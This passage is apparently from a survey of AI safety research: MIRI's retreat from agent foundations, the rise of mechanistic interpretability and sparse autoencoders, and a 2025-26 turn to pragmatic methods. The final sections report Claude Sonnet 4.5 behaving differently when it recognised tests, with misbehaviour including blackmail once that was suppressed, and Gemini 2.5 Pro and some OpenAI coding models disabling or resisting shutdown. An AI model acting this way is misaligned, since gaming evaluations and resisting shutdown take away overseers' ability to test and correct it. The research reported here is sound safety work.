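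The jobs MIRI offers have changed along with its mission. For 2026 MIRI planned an eight-week fellowship in technical governance, which covers questions such as how to verify that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model. One of the fellowship's main aims was to find full-time staff. On the book's first anniversary, Duncan Sabien of MIRI offered 1,000 free electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". MIRI still supports a little technical alignment research, but it no longer has a team for the agenda that made it well known.

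### Did the evidence change their minds?

MIRI's leaders stopped working on agent foundations because they thought the problem was too hard to solve in the time left, not because they had decided it was a bad problem to work on. MIRI's staff still speak well of the research, and one of them told potential donors in late 2025 that it had been a clear success for its time.

If time were the only obstacle, though, MIRI's new mission should have made agent foundations more attractive. One reader of the 2024 announcement argued that pausing AI is useful because it gives people time to work, and asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor research on the problems they would need to solve. Part of the answer, which Bourgon had already given, is that the research is unlikely to succeed unless policy first provides more time. A small organisation could reasonably put all its effort into the pause.

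But Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity should make people smarter before it attempts to align such systems. On this view, even a long pause would not make Garrabrant's team a good investment, because the researchers who eventually solved the problem would be much more capable than anyone alive. The difficulty of the problem therefore seems to have mattered more to them than the shortage of time.

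Their conviction seems to have given way to evidence. Two years after Soares wrote hopefully about the new directions, he and Yudkowsky publicly gave up on a project that they had designed themselves and had the money to continue. They later withdrew support from a programme they had championed for a decade. Many research organisations would have renamed the project and carried on. Soares also deserves credit for not claiming to know why the project had failed.

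The less flattering interpretation is that they kept believing the problem was hard after they stopped believing in any solution, and that no result was ever likely to change their minds about its difficulty. MIRI stated in 2020 that losing confidence in its own project had not made it less pessimistic about other people's. But the project could have failed either because alignment was extremely hard for everybody or because MIRI was poor at choosing and running alignment projects. Suppose, with invented figures, that it had a 95% chance of failing if the first explanation was true and a 90% chance if the second was. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then give the first about a 51% chance. The failure was almost no help in telling them apart, and if the second explanation was true, MIRI's low opinion of other approaches also deserved less trust.

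MIRI could fairly answer that it had been too optimistic about its own plan, and that discovering this gave it no reason to become more optimistic about everyone else's. But it had also misjudged which technical ideas were promising, and it relied on the same sort of judgement when it dismissed the alternatives.

Clara Collier made a related complaint in her review of the 2025 book for *Asterisk* magazine. She argued that Yudkowsky had formed his views when he expected AI to look very different from today's neural networks, and that the change had not altered his conclusions. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how AI was built, because if a system that its designers understand completely is hard to align, one that nobody understands must be harder. The reply is coherent, but it means that a dramatic change in the technology could make MIRI more worried and apparently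 could not make it less so. Collier's point that present systems learn from human writing, and so may absorb human values, deserves at least some weight.

MIRI's leaders seem to have changed their minds about what they could achieve, but hardly at all about what anyone else could. They revised their view of their own prospects fairly quickly, even though it meant giving up a great deal. Their evidence about other people's prospects was much weaker, and their confidence did not reflect that.

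### Who carried on, and with what money

Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet secured a grant. He opened a Patreon account so supporters could pay him monthly. Commenters told him to add more expensive tiers, since he would have needed hundreds of people at the existing top tier to make up a salary. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he was doing, and he mostly did.

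Demski's main programme grew out of the old question of how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. He asks under what conditions an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve some property that matters for safety, even if it changes everything else. The agent has to trust the new version on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. Demski hopes the same theory will help people decide when they can justifiably trust an AI. This links his work to practical use more clearly than the 2014 agenda did, though the theory still depends on theorems that nobody has proved.

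He also wanted to work in the open. Secret research at MIRI had left him feeling burned out, and he thought the lack of feedback slowed the research considerably, though some colleagues believed otherwise. He never quite understood what was supposed to happen if they found something good enough. After leaving, he began holding some of his research calls in public.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames had meanwhile given the agenda a new way to describe an agent. The standard model starts with an agent and an environment that exchange signals through a fixed channel. A Cartesian frame instead starts with a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of ways the environment might be, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. For example, a table might have rows for "take an umbrella" and "leave it", columns for "rain" and "no rain", and the four resulting worlds in its cells. The same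 worlds can fill many different tables, depending on whether one treats, say, a company or each of its employees as an agent. Garrabrant could then ask precisely when one agent is part of another, which is hard even to state if the boundary between agent and environment is fixed from the start.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, deals with an agent too small to model its whole world. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to a list of complete hypotheses, and its guarantees can fail if the truth is not on the list. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. In the simplest version, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest.

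Suppose an agent sees an endless string of 0s and 1s and may bet a dollar at even odds on each digit. Every second digit is 0, while the others come from a process far too complicated for it to model. The hypothesis "every second digit is 0" says nothing about the rest, so H contains every distribution that fits it. The agent bets on 0 at every second digit and wins each time. It declines to bet on the other digits, because in the worst case it would lose. It has learned the part of the world it can understand and protected itself against the part it can't. (The price is caution, since it may pass up bets that would in fact have paid.)

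This work found supporters outside MIRI. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that researchers on the MATS training programme had extended the approach to bargaining. ALTER also said it was splitting off its own work in this area, and was hopeful about new money from ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research.

John Wentworth's work on abstraction never depended on a MIRI salary. He studies which concepts different minds will share. In 2025 he and David Lorell proved a result about two reasoners who make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables. In a long series of tosses of a bent coin, for example, the hidden variable could be how strongly the coin favours heads. Once you know this bias, earlier tosses don't help you predict later ones, and you can estimate it well from either half of the series. Wentworth and Lorell showed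 that when a variable has both properties, any other reasoner's variables must carry the same information, at least approximately, if they also account for the connection between the tosses. If human concepts such as "diamond" or "person" met these conditions, an AI that predicted the world equally well would have something corresponding to them inside it. It is an open question whether the concepts people care about most meet the conditions.

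The sums can be very small. *Steve Petersen seeking funding*, an appeal posted on LessWrong, asked for $12,000 a semester to free a philosopher from teaching one course so that he could work on a theory of abstraction. Other researchers have left agent foundations or are deciding whether to. Kwa wanted projects with better feedback, and was most excited about interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI systems. In *Retrospective 12 sic months since MIRI*, another former researcher described finding a question that the choice between MIRI-style and other research depended on, and recruiting four students to help test it by experiment, a kind of test MIRI itself seldom had.

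### Whether the agenda survived

Agent foundations has survived as a set of questions and a way of working on them. Several of the people who know it best still publish, and some of their results are more general than those from the MIRI years. Resolution is also interested in the area, so work might continue there.

Agent foundations is in worse shape as an organised programme. MIRI had provided salaries, a steady supply of recruits and a common list of problems. One supporter first drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, then concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than staying in an organisation that had lost hope in their work. He helped the departing team look for a legal home, and reported in 2024 that its members had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda. Others thought a shared agenda was unnecessary and that individuals should follow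 whatever seemed most promising. That may well suit this kind of research, but it makes it harder for newcomers to join and for funders to know what they are paying for.

The explanation of how success would make AI safer has changed the most. Yudkowsky once expected careful builders to apply the theory before they made anything dangerous, but he no longer expects this to happen in time. The supporter who drafted the letter hoped instead that the theory would be ready if AI systems became able to do much of the remaining alignment research. This would ease the shortage of time, since work that might take people decades could go much faster. It would help less with the difficulty of the work, because someone would still have to tell a correct theory from one that merely looked convincing.

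## Mechanistic interpretability: how one researcher's programme became a large field

Mechanistic interpretability has an advantage over agent foundations because its subject already exists. MIRI's mathematicians had to reason about ideal agents, whereas anyone who wants to reverse-engineer a neural network can download one and start. Chris Olah was one of the first people to attempt this systematically. He worked on it at Google, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, which he helped found.

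A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. In the networks Olah studied, a neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. In 2018 Olah began trying to explain individual neurons from their weights, and colleagues at OpenAI soon extended the work.

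### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the programme as three claims:

- **Features.** The basic unit of a network is the feature, something in the input that the network responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer, and people can understand it.
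- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it was useful to state a strong version of an idea even if it might turn out to be false, so the programme began as a working commitment in the sense used earlier.

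Their best evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It contains a family of neurons that each respond to a curve at a particular angle. If a researcher gradually rotates the picture, one neuron stops responding and the next in the family starts. The weights show that each neuron detects its curve by combining positive input from cruder curve detectors along the curve's path with negative input from those at opposing angles. The team then set the weights by hand according to this account, and their hand-built neurons behaved much like the originals. It is hard to rebuild something you have misunderstood, so this is good evidence that people can understand at least some parts of the network.

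Many machine learning researchers doubted that such parts were typical. Some thought that networks recognise objects mainly by texture, or by patterns people can't perceive, and that researchers had misinterpreted the neurons that looked like object detectors. One online commenter, who had not yet read the essay, said that very deep networks looked more like a continuous massaging of the data than a series of sensible steps. Some interpretability researchers also worried that others saw their work as too qualitative to be science.

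Olah and colleagues replied that their claims about circuits were easy to test, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights. They also pointed out that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he saw through one, and that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. This is a fair defence of looking closely, but it doesn't establish how much of a network people can understand. For that, they relied on an impression formed over thousands of hours of studying neurons.

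Universality had the weakest support of the claims in "Zoom In". The paper reported a few simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks, and called this evidence "anecdotal". It said the programme could survive without universality, though researchers might then have to study a handful of important models and hope they stopped changing every year.

### Why one neuron responds to cats and cars

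InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits much harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The team found that one layer of the network has a neuron that detects only cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

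The problem got worse when Olah's group moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Dario Amodei recalled in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the group could interpret some neurons immediately, but that the vast majority were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the effect in networks small enough to see exactly what was happening. They invented the features and represented them as a list of numbers, x, that are mostly zero. The network had to compress x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then recover the original as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable constants.

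Suppose there are three features but h has only two numbers, so h is a point on a plane. The network can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120° between any two, so that their tips form a triangle. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, then h is the tip of the first arrow. To recover the features, the network measures how far h points along each arrow, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, leaving 1, 0 and 0, the features' true strengths. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers those two features at half their true strength.

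The arrangement therefore works well if the features are rare. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together less than 1% of the time. That rises to 50% if each is present half the time. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks. Given five common features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important. When the features were rare, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

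Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer might therefore hold far more features than it has neurons. If so, Olah's claim that features are directions could still be true, but researchers would not find the features by examining neurons one at a time.

A sceptic could fairly complain that superposition let researchers explain away the programme's worst evidence. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. But the hypothesis also suggested a test. If it was true, some method should be able to separate the mixed signals into features people can recognise.

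### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method that Olah's team settled on was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that they train on the internal activity of the first. It takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The autoencoder calculates each fᵢ(x) from x with one layer of weights and a ReLU, so no feature can have a negative strength. Training adjusts the directions and the weights to minimise the average, over many examples, of

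‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rewritten ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long. λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the researchers will give up for fewer active features.

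The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three arrows add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 0 and 0 describe the same point as strengths of 3, 2 and 2. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one feature.

This doesn't guarantee that the model uses these features, because a short description can still be wrong. Researchers have to check that separately, for instance by changing a feature's strength and seeing what the model does.

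### What the autoencoders found

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They had first spent a long time trying to train models without superposition, but learned that removing it would not give each neuron a single meaning. Suppose four contexts are equally common, each has its own correct next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model is certain there but has to guess among three words elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

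The autoencoder did better. They trained it on 8 billion examples of the neurons' activity and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the places where the feature was active. No single neuron behaved similarly. They repeated the procedure on a second model, trained from a different random start, and found a closely matching feature, which modestly supports universality.

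To see whether typical features were this clear, one author scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. A score above 8 meant quite easy to interpret. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant the author couldn't even form a guess about the typical neuron. When the team replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's version, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally got from that layer, and a dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. But the team had no satisfactory measure of success and trusted human judgement more than any of their metrics.

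*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) moved from a one-layer model, which critics could still call a toy, to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the activity halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any word or word fragment, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in that activity.

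Some of the features were abstract. One responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but did not respond to the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers activated it while the model was reading correct code, the model reported an error that did not exist. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

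The dictionaries were also incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion words might need a dictionary of around a billion working features. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million words and word fragments. Amodei later wrote that the method had found over 30 million features in this model, but only about 12 million of them were working.

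Another criticism came from a reader's notes, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, which praised the work but warned that naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly gives a false sense of security. Most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that weak activity was less specific, and argued that strong activity has the most effect on what the model does. That answer is reasonable for steering a model but less reassuring for ruling out hidden behaviour, which might involve only weak activity.

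### Tracing circuits in a language model

A list of features shows what a model represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic's team returned to circuits. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which replaces part of the model with a more readable imitation, made of features that reproduce the output of the model's neurons. For each prompt, the researchers add a correction for the imitation's errors, then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

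Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using an imitation of the model with 30 million features. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of how features influenced one another suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found evidence of a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside this one.

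In another experiment, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. Researchers had often assumed that a model trained to predict one word at a time would choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

These are among the best results the programme has produced, and Lindsey and colleagues were careful about their limits. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. It took as given the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words. The imitation may also reach the right answer by a different route from the original, so they needed to test their graphs on the real model.

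### How much is enough?

In 2020 critics of the programme mainly asked whether networks had any understandable parts, but by 2023 they were asking whether researchers could understand enough of them to matter. The clearest version of this argument is in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written exchange from 2023. In it, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, put the doubts to Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

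The sceptics' case rested on how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. Suppose, with invented figures, that an untrained model has an error of 10, an old and harmless model has an error of 3, and a dangerously capable one has an error of 2. An explanation could account for 7 of the 8 points of improvement from the first model to the last, or about 88%, while describing only what the old model could already do. For real models, the sceptics estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than match GPT-3.5's, and they wanted explanations to cover about 99%.

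Published explanations of model components were far from complete. One of the field's favourite discoveries was the induction head, a part of a model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. The participants guessed that this description accounted for perhaps 10–20% of what such parts contribute. Nanda's best example was a component that stops the model from repeating words. His students could account for 77% of its effect, but only 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

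Nanda doubted the bar had to be so high. He thought that GPT-4 was better mainly because it got a few crucial things right, and that an explanation might capture those without covering everything else. He also suspected that some of the missing performance was an artefact, because replacing one part of a model disturbs the others. But he conceded that he would be notably less optimistic if he came to believe 99% was necessary. He was already fairly pessimistic about listing every feature in a model to prove that none was deceptive.

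I think the sceptics had the stronger argument about the ambitious goal. If the dangerous abilities are concentrated in a few places, as Nanda suggested, a high average score can't show that anyone has explained them. His point is a much stronger defence of modest uses, where a rough understanding of a behaviour may be enough. There was no agreed standard for a complete explanation, and ARC's more formal approach is partly an attempt to supply one.

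They also disagreed about what justifies starting a research programme. Nanda was willing to pursue something that looked promising even if he struggled to say why, provided that experiments gave him some feedback. The sceptics wanted either steady improvement on a useful task or a clear argument that the work would eventually be useful. They accepted that superposition might have caused all the messy results so far and that somebody might solve it, but they objected to treating those results as encouragement. Even so, they thought mechanistic interpretability was a reasonable bet for some of the field's resources, and they had become somewhat more positive after the 2023 autoencoder results.

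### From a handful of people to hundreds

By July 2025, when Nanda spoke to Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred, consistent with Shallow Review's estimate for reverse engineering. Author lists give a rough idea of how Olah's group grew. "Zoom In" had six authors, "Toy Models of Superposition" had 16, and the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had 27. The group's public list of work has four entries for 2022, seven for 2023, 13 for 2024 and 18 for the first eleven months of 2025, though many of these are short updates.

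Olah's group worked hard to recruit outsiders. Early in "Zoom In", the team invited readers to an open online channel where outsiders were already giving them detailed feedback. After the move to language models, Anthropic published exercises, informal video talks and descriptions of its software alongside its first technical paper. It also published essays such as "Interpretability Dreams" (2023), which explained the long-term aims of the technical work, so newcomers had both a goal and exercises they could start right away.

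The tools spread further in 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone draw the graphs for several freely available models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an outside group. According to Neuronpedia, the website that displays the graphs, several groups, including the nonprofit EleutherAI, have re-implemented the method.

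Nanda did much of the teaching. In the 2023 exchange he asked the sceptics for project ideas to give to his "new army" of students at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Three earlier students had produced the work on repeated words, and one of them, Callum McDougall, later co-authored Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 papers. Nanda recruited people without promising them success, and he later said he had thought the ambitious version had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal.

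Amodei sounded much more confident. In his 2025 essay he wrote that recent results made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said Anthropic was "doubling down" and investing in interpretability start-ups, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more into their own teams. He set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, but he would bet only that interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose advanced models within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. The goal and the bet may not describe exactly the same capability. Still, the 2027 date seems to reflect how soon he thought the world would need the technology, and a reader could easily have mistaken it for a forecast.

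### What made the field grow

Olah's conviction mattered most at two points. He started reading weights in 2018, when many colleagues doubted that they contained anything meaningful. Then, after moving to language models, his group found that most neurons made no sense. A team that believed less in understandable features might have concluded that its central claim was false. Olah's group treated the confusing neurons as a problem to solve, though it did not produce a convincing partial solution until 2023.

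Other people would probably have found the solution without Olah and his colleagues, since at least two outside groups were working on sparse autoencoders at about the same time. But those groups were responding to "Toy Models of Superposition", in which Olah's team had defined the problem clearly enough for others to work on it.

Most of the growth after that probably came from the field's results and from how easy its experiments were to run. Much of the work needs little computing power, as Amodei pointed out when he encouraged academics to join. A student can train a toy model or examine a small public one, and will usually find something within weeks. The findings are also easy to show to other people. Logical induction was arguably a deeper result than the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but people could see the feature's effect by chatting with a model. MIRI's champions were at least as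 committed as Olah and had secure funding for years, yet agent foundations never grew like this, so conviction and money can't fully explain the growth.

Lab money made the largest experiments possible. Nobody outside Anthropic could have trained 34 million features on the internals of its commercial model. This money is hard to separate from Olah's conviction, because he and Amodei were friends who left OpenAI together and made interpretability central to the new company from the beginning, before any of the important results on language models. Amodei was also a co-author of the superposition paper, so he was not an outsider persuaded by the evidence when he backed interpretability in 2025.

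The size of the field is weak evidence for Olah's original claims, because people joined when the work was feasible, interesting and increasingly well funded, and many never expected anyone to understand a whole network. Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability had probably become too popular compared with other alignment research. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that its team was still refining its work on features in May 2026, but by then disappointing test results for sparse autoencoders had led many researchers to adopt more modest goals.

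## The retreat from full reverse engineering, 2025 to 2026

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of features from a large dictionary. The team then tried to use them for a practical task and reported in March 2025 that a much simpler method worked better. By the end of that year, it had given up full reverse engineering as its main goal. Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to build the agenda, described a similar change in December 2026.

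### A practical test

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder's dictionary against, and such a list may not exist. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team therefore looked for a task that people outside interpretability would care about. They reasoned that if autoencoders would one day help with hard problems such as catching a deceptive model, autoencoders should already make possible something that was difficult without them.

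They chose the task of detecting harmful requests. Users who want a model's help with a crime often add a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to stop the model refusing. A detector trained on old jailbreaks must also work on new ones. The team expected autoencoders to have an advantage because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

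The competing detector was a linear probe, about the simplest kind there is. It multiplies each number in the model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The autoencoder version did the same with the strengths of 1 to 50 features from the dictionary. Both used activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that anyone can download.

The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, a mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and added four jailbreaks to some of them. It then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

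Each detector was scored on the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not separate even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

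The autoencoder caused part of the trouble by discarding information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by nearly 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranked about one pair in 20 the wrong way round, up from about one in 1,000.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmless prompts from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the final comparison. The linear probes benefited from the cleaning too, so the comparison somewhat understated what autoencoders can do. Linear probes also need labelled examples of whatever they should detect. An autoencoder's ready-made dictionary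 of features might still help with dangers nobody has thought of, since nobody can supply examples of those.

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but did not think it justified a change of direction by itself. Harmful intent is a fuzzy concept, and in hindsight they were unsure whether even a perfect dictionary should have won. But other researchers were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets and found that simple methods could also do most of the other jobs people had proposed for autoencoders, including finding flaws in data. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, their summary, described the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. Other groups reported failures when they used autoencoders to make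 models forget things or to steer them. Researchers at Anthropic had found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting biological misuse, but there were few such successes.

Several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a truly useful method would lose a given comparison 60% of the time and a disappointing one 90% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds should be 60% confident that the method is disappointing after one loss, and about 84% confident after four independent losses. The real losses were not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies of probes, so the true shift should be smaller. Still, Smith and colleagues reasonably argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find convincing cases where they won.

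The team decided to work less on autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. It did not say that everyone should stop, and it left open a return if someone made progress on the main flaws.

### Why the scores gave no warning

During 2024 the team had judged its autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations and how few features they needed. It found designs that did better on these measures and showed that the method still worked on the largest models. Yet Nanda, Smith and colleagues later wrote that in the six months after Anthropic's first big autoencoder paper, they had not learned much about whether the method could make a model's activity understandable. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew what to conclude from an error that was smaller than before but not zero, or how small it had to get.

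A reconstruction score weights signals by their size, which may have little to do with their importance. Suppose a model's activity is the sum of 100 independent signals, and the one that represents harmful intent makes up 0.5% of the total variation. An autoencoder could miss that signal, reproduce the other 99 perfectly, and score 99.5%, yet be useless for detecting harmful intent. An improvement from 90% to 95% might also come entirely from signals that don't matter for safety.

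Scores for how understandable the features are can also mislead, because researchers usually average them over all the features in the dictionary. Smith and colleagues imagined a dictionary in which almost every feature responds to one particular pair of words, while a few incomprehensible features account for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Its average score would be excellent because nearly all its features are easy to describe. They recommended also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

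Later work supported these worries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four leading designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Autoencoders may do better or worse on real models, but the experiment shows that a respectable reconstruction score is little evidence that they have found the true features.

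The team had therefore spent months improving a metric that did not measure whether its central hope was justified. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described having mediocre metrics, trying to raise them and not knowing whether this helped. The team got out of this situation when it made a prediction about something other than the autoencoder itself, and that prediction turned out to be false.

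### The pragmatic vision

In the summer of 2025, Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the field's most ambitious vision, which Nanda had once shared, was "probably dead". In December Nanda and his colleagues set out what they were doing instead. They asked researchers to start with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on current models where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. They recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. They advised researchers following a hunch to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and to look for an objective test of the idea when the time ran out.

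Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it noticed. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic then tried to suppress this recognition.

The method takes only a few lines of code. The researchers record the model's activations on a prompt that describes a test and on one that describes a conversation with a real user. They subtract the second set from the first to get a steering vector, v = x(test) − x(user), which roughly represents the idea "this is a test". During the evaluation, they replace the model's activations x with x − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. With its recognition of the test partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

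Nanda and colleagues drew several lessons from this. A pair of prompts was enough to make the best steering vector. Autoencoders did not beat it, although in 2024 Nanda's team would have predicted that they would make this sort of steering easier. Lindsey's group rescued an important safety test with only a very partial understanding of what was happening inside the model. Nobody could have done the experiment a year earlier, because earlier models did not show the behaviour strongly enough.

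The experiment is stronger evidence that the 0% rate was unreliable than that the true rate is 8%. A vector made from one pair of prompts may contain more than awareness of tests, so adding or removing it might cause bad behaviour rather than reveal it. Nanda and colleagues raised this possibility but doubted that it explained the result. They also reported that several other steering vectors stopped the model talking about being tested but did not make it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. The rate therefore depends on the choice of vector, and nobody knows what it would be if Sonnet 4.5 believed it was dealing with real people.

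The example is a strong argument for using simple methods and studying the newest models, but a weaker one for choosing a proxy task as the measurement in advance. By Nanda and colleagues' own account, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. His group of five also had early access to new models that few others could study, so almost anything they looked at was likely to be interesting.

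A second example comes from the DeepMind team's own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer, and the researchers told it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction came first. Once they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. The team never had to look inside the network. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted anyway.)

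Nanda and colleagues still thought autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for. For example, some of their students had found features that activated when a model recognised a person or place it knew facts about. By changing the strength of these features, they could make the model invent facts about unknown people or claim not to know things it did know. Nanda's rule of thumb is that autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what is going on, but simpler methods work better when they already know which concept they are looking for.

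One commenter suspected that a field preoccupied with near-term impact would stop looking for fundamental insights, and pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The commenter also thought many safety researchers had already given up on solving alignment without noticing. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that such work could make the difference between catastrophe and safety.

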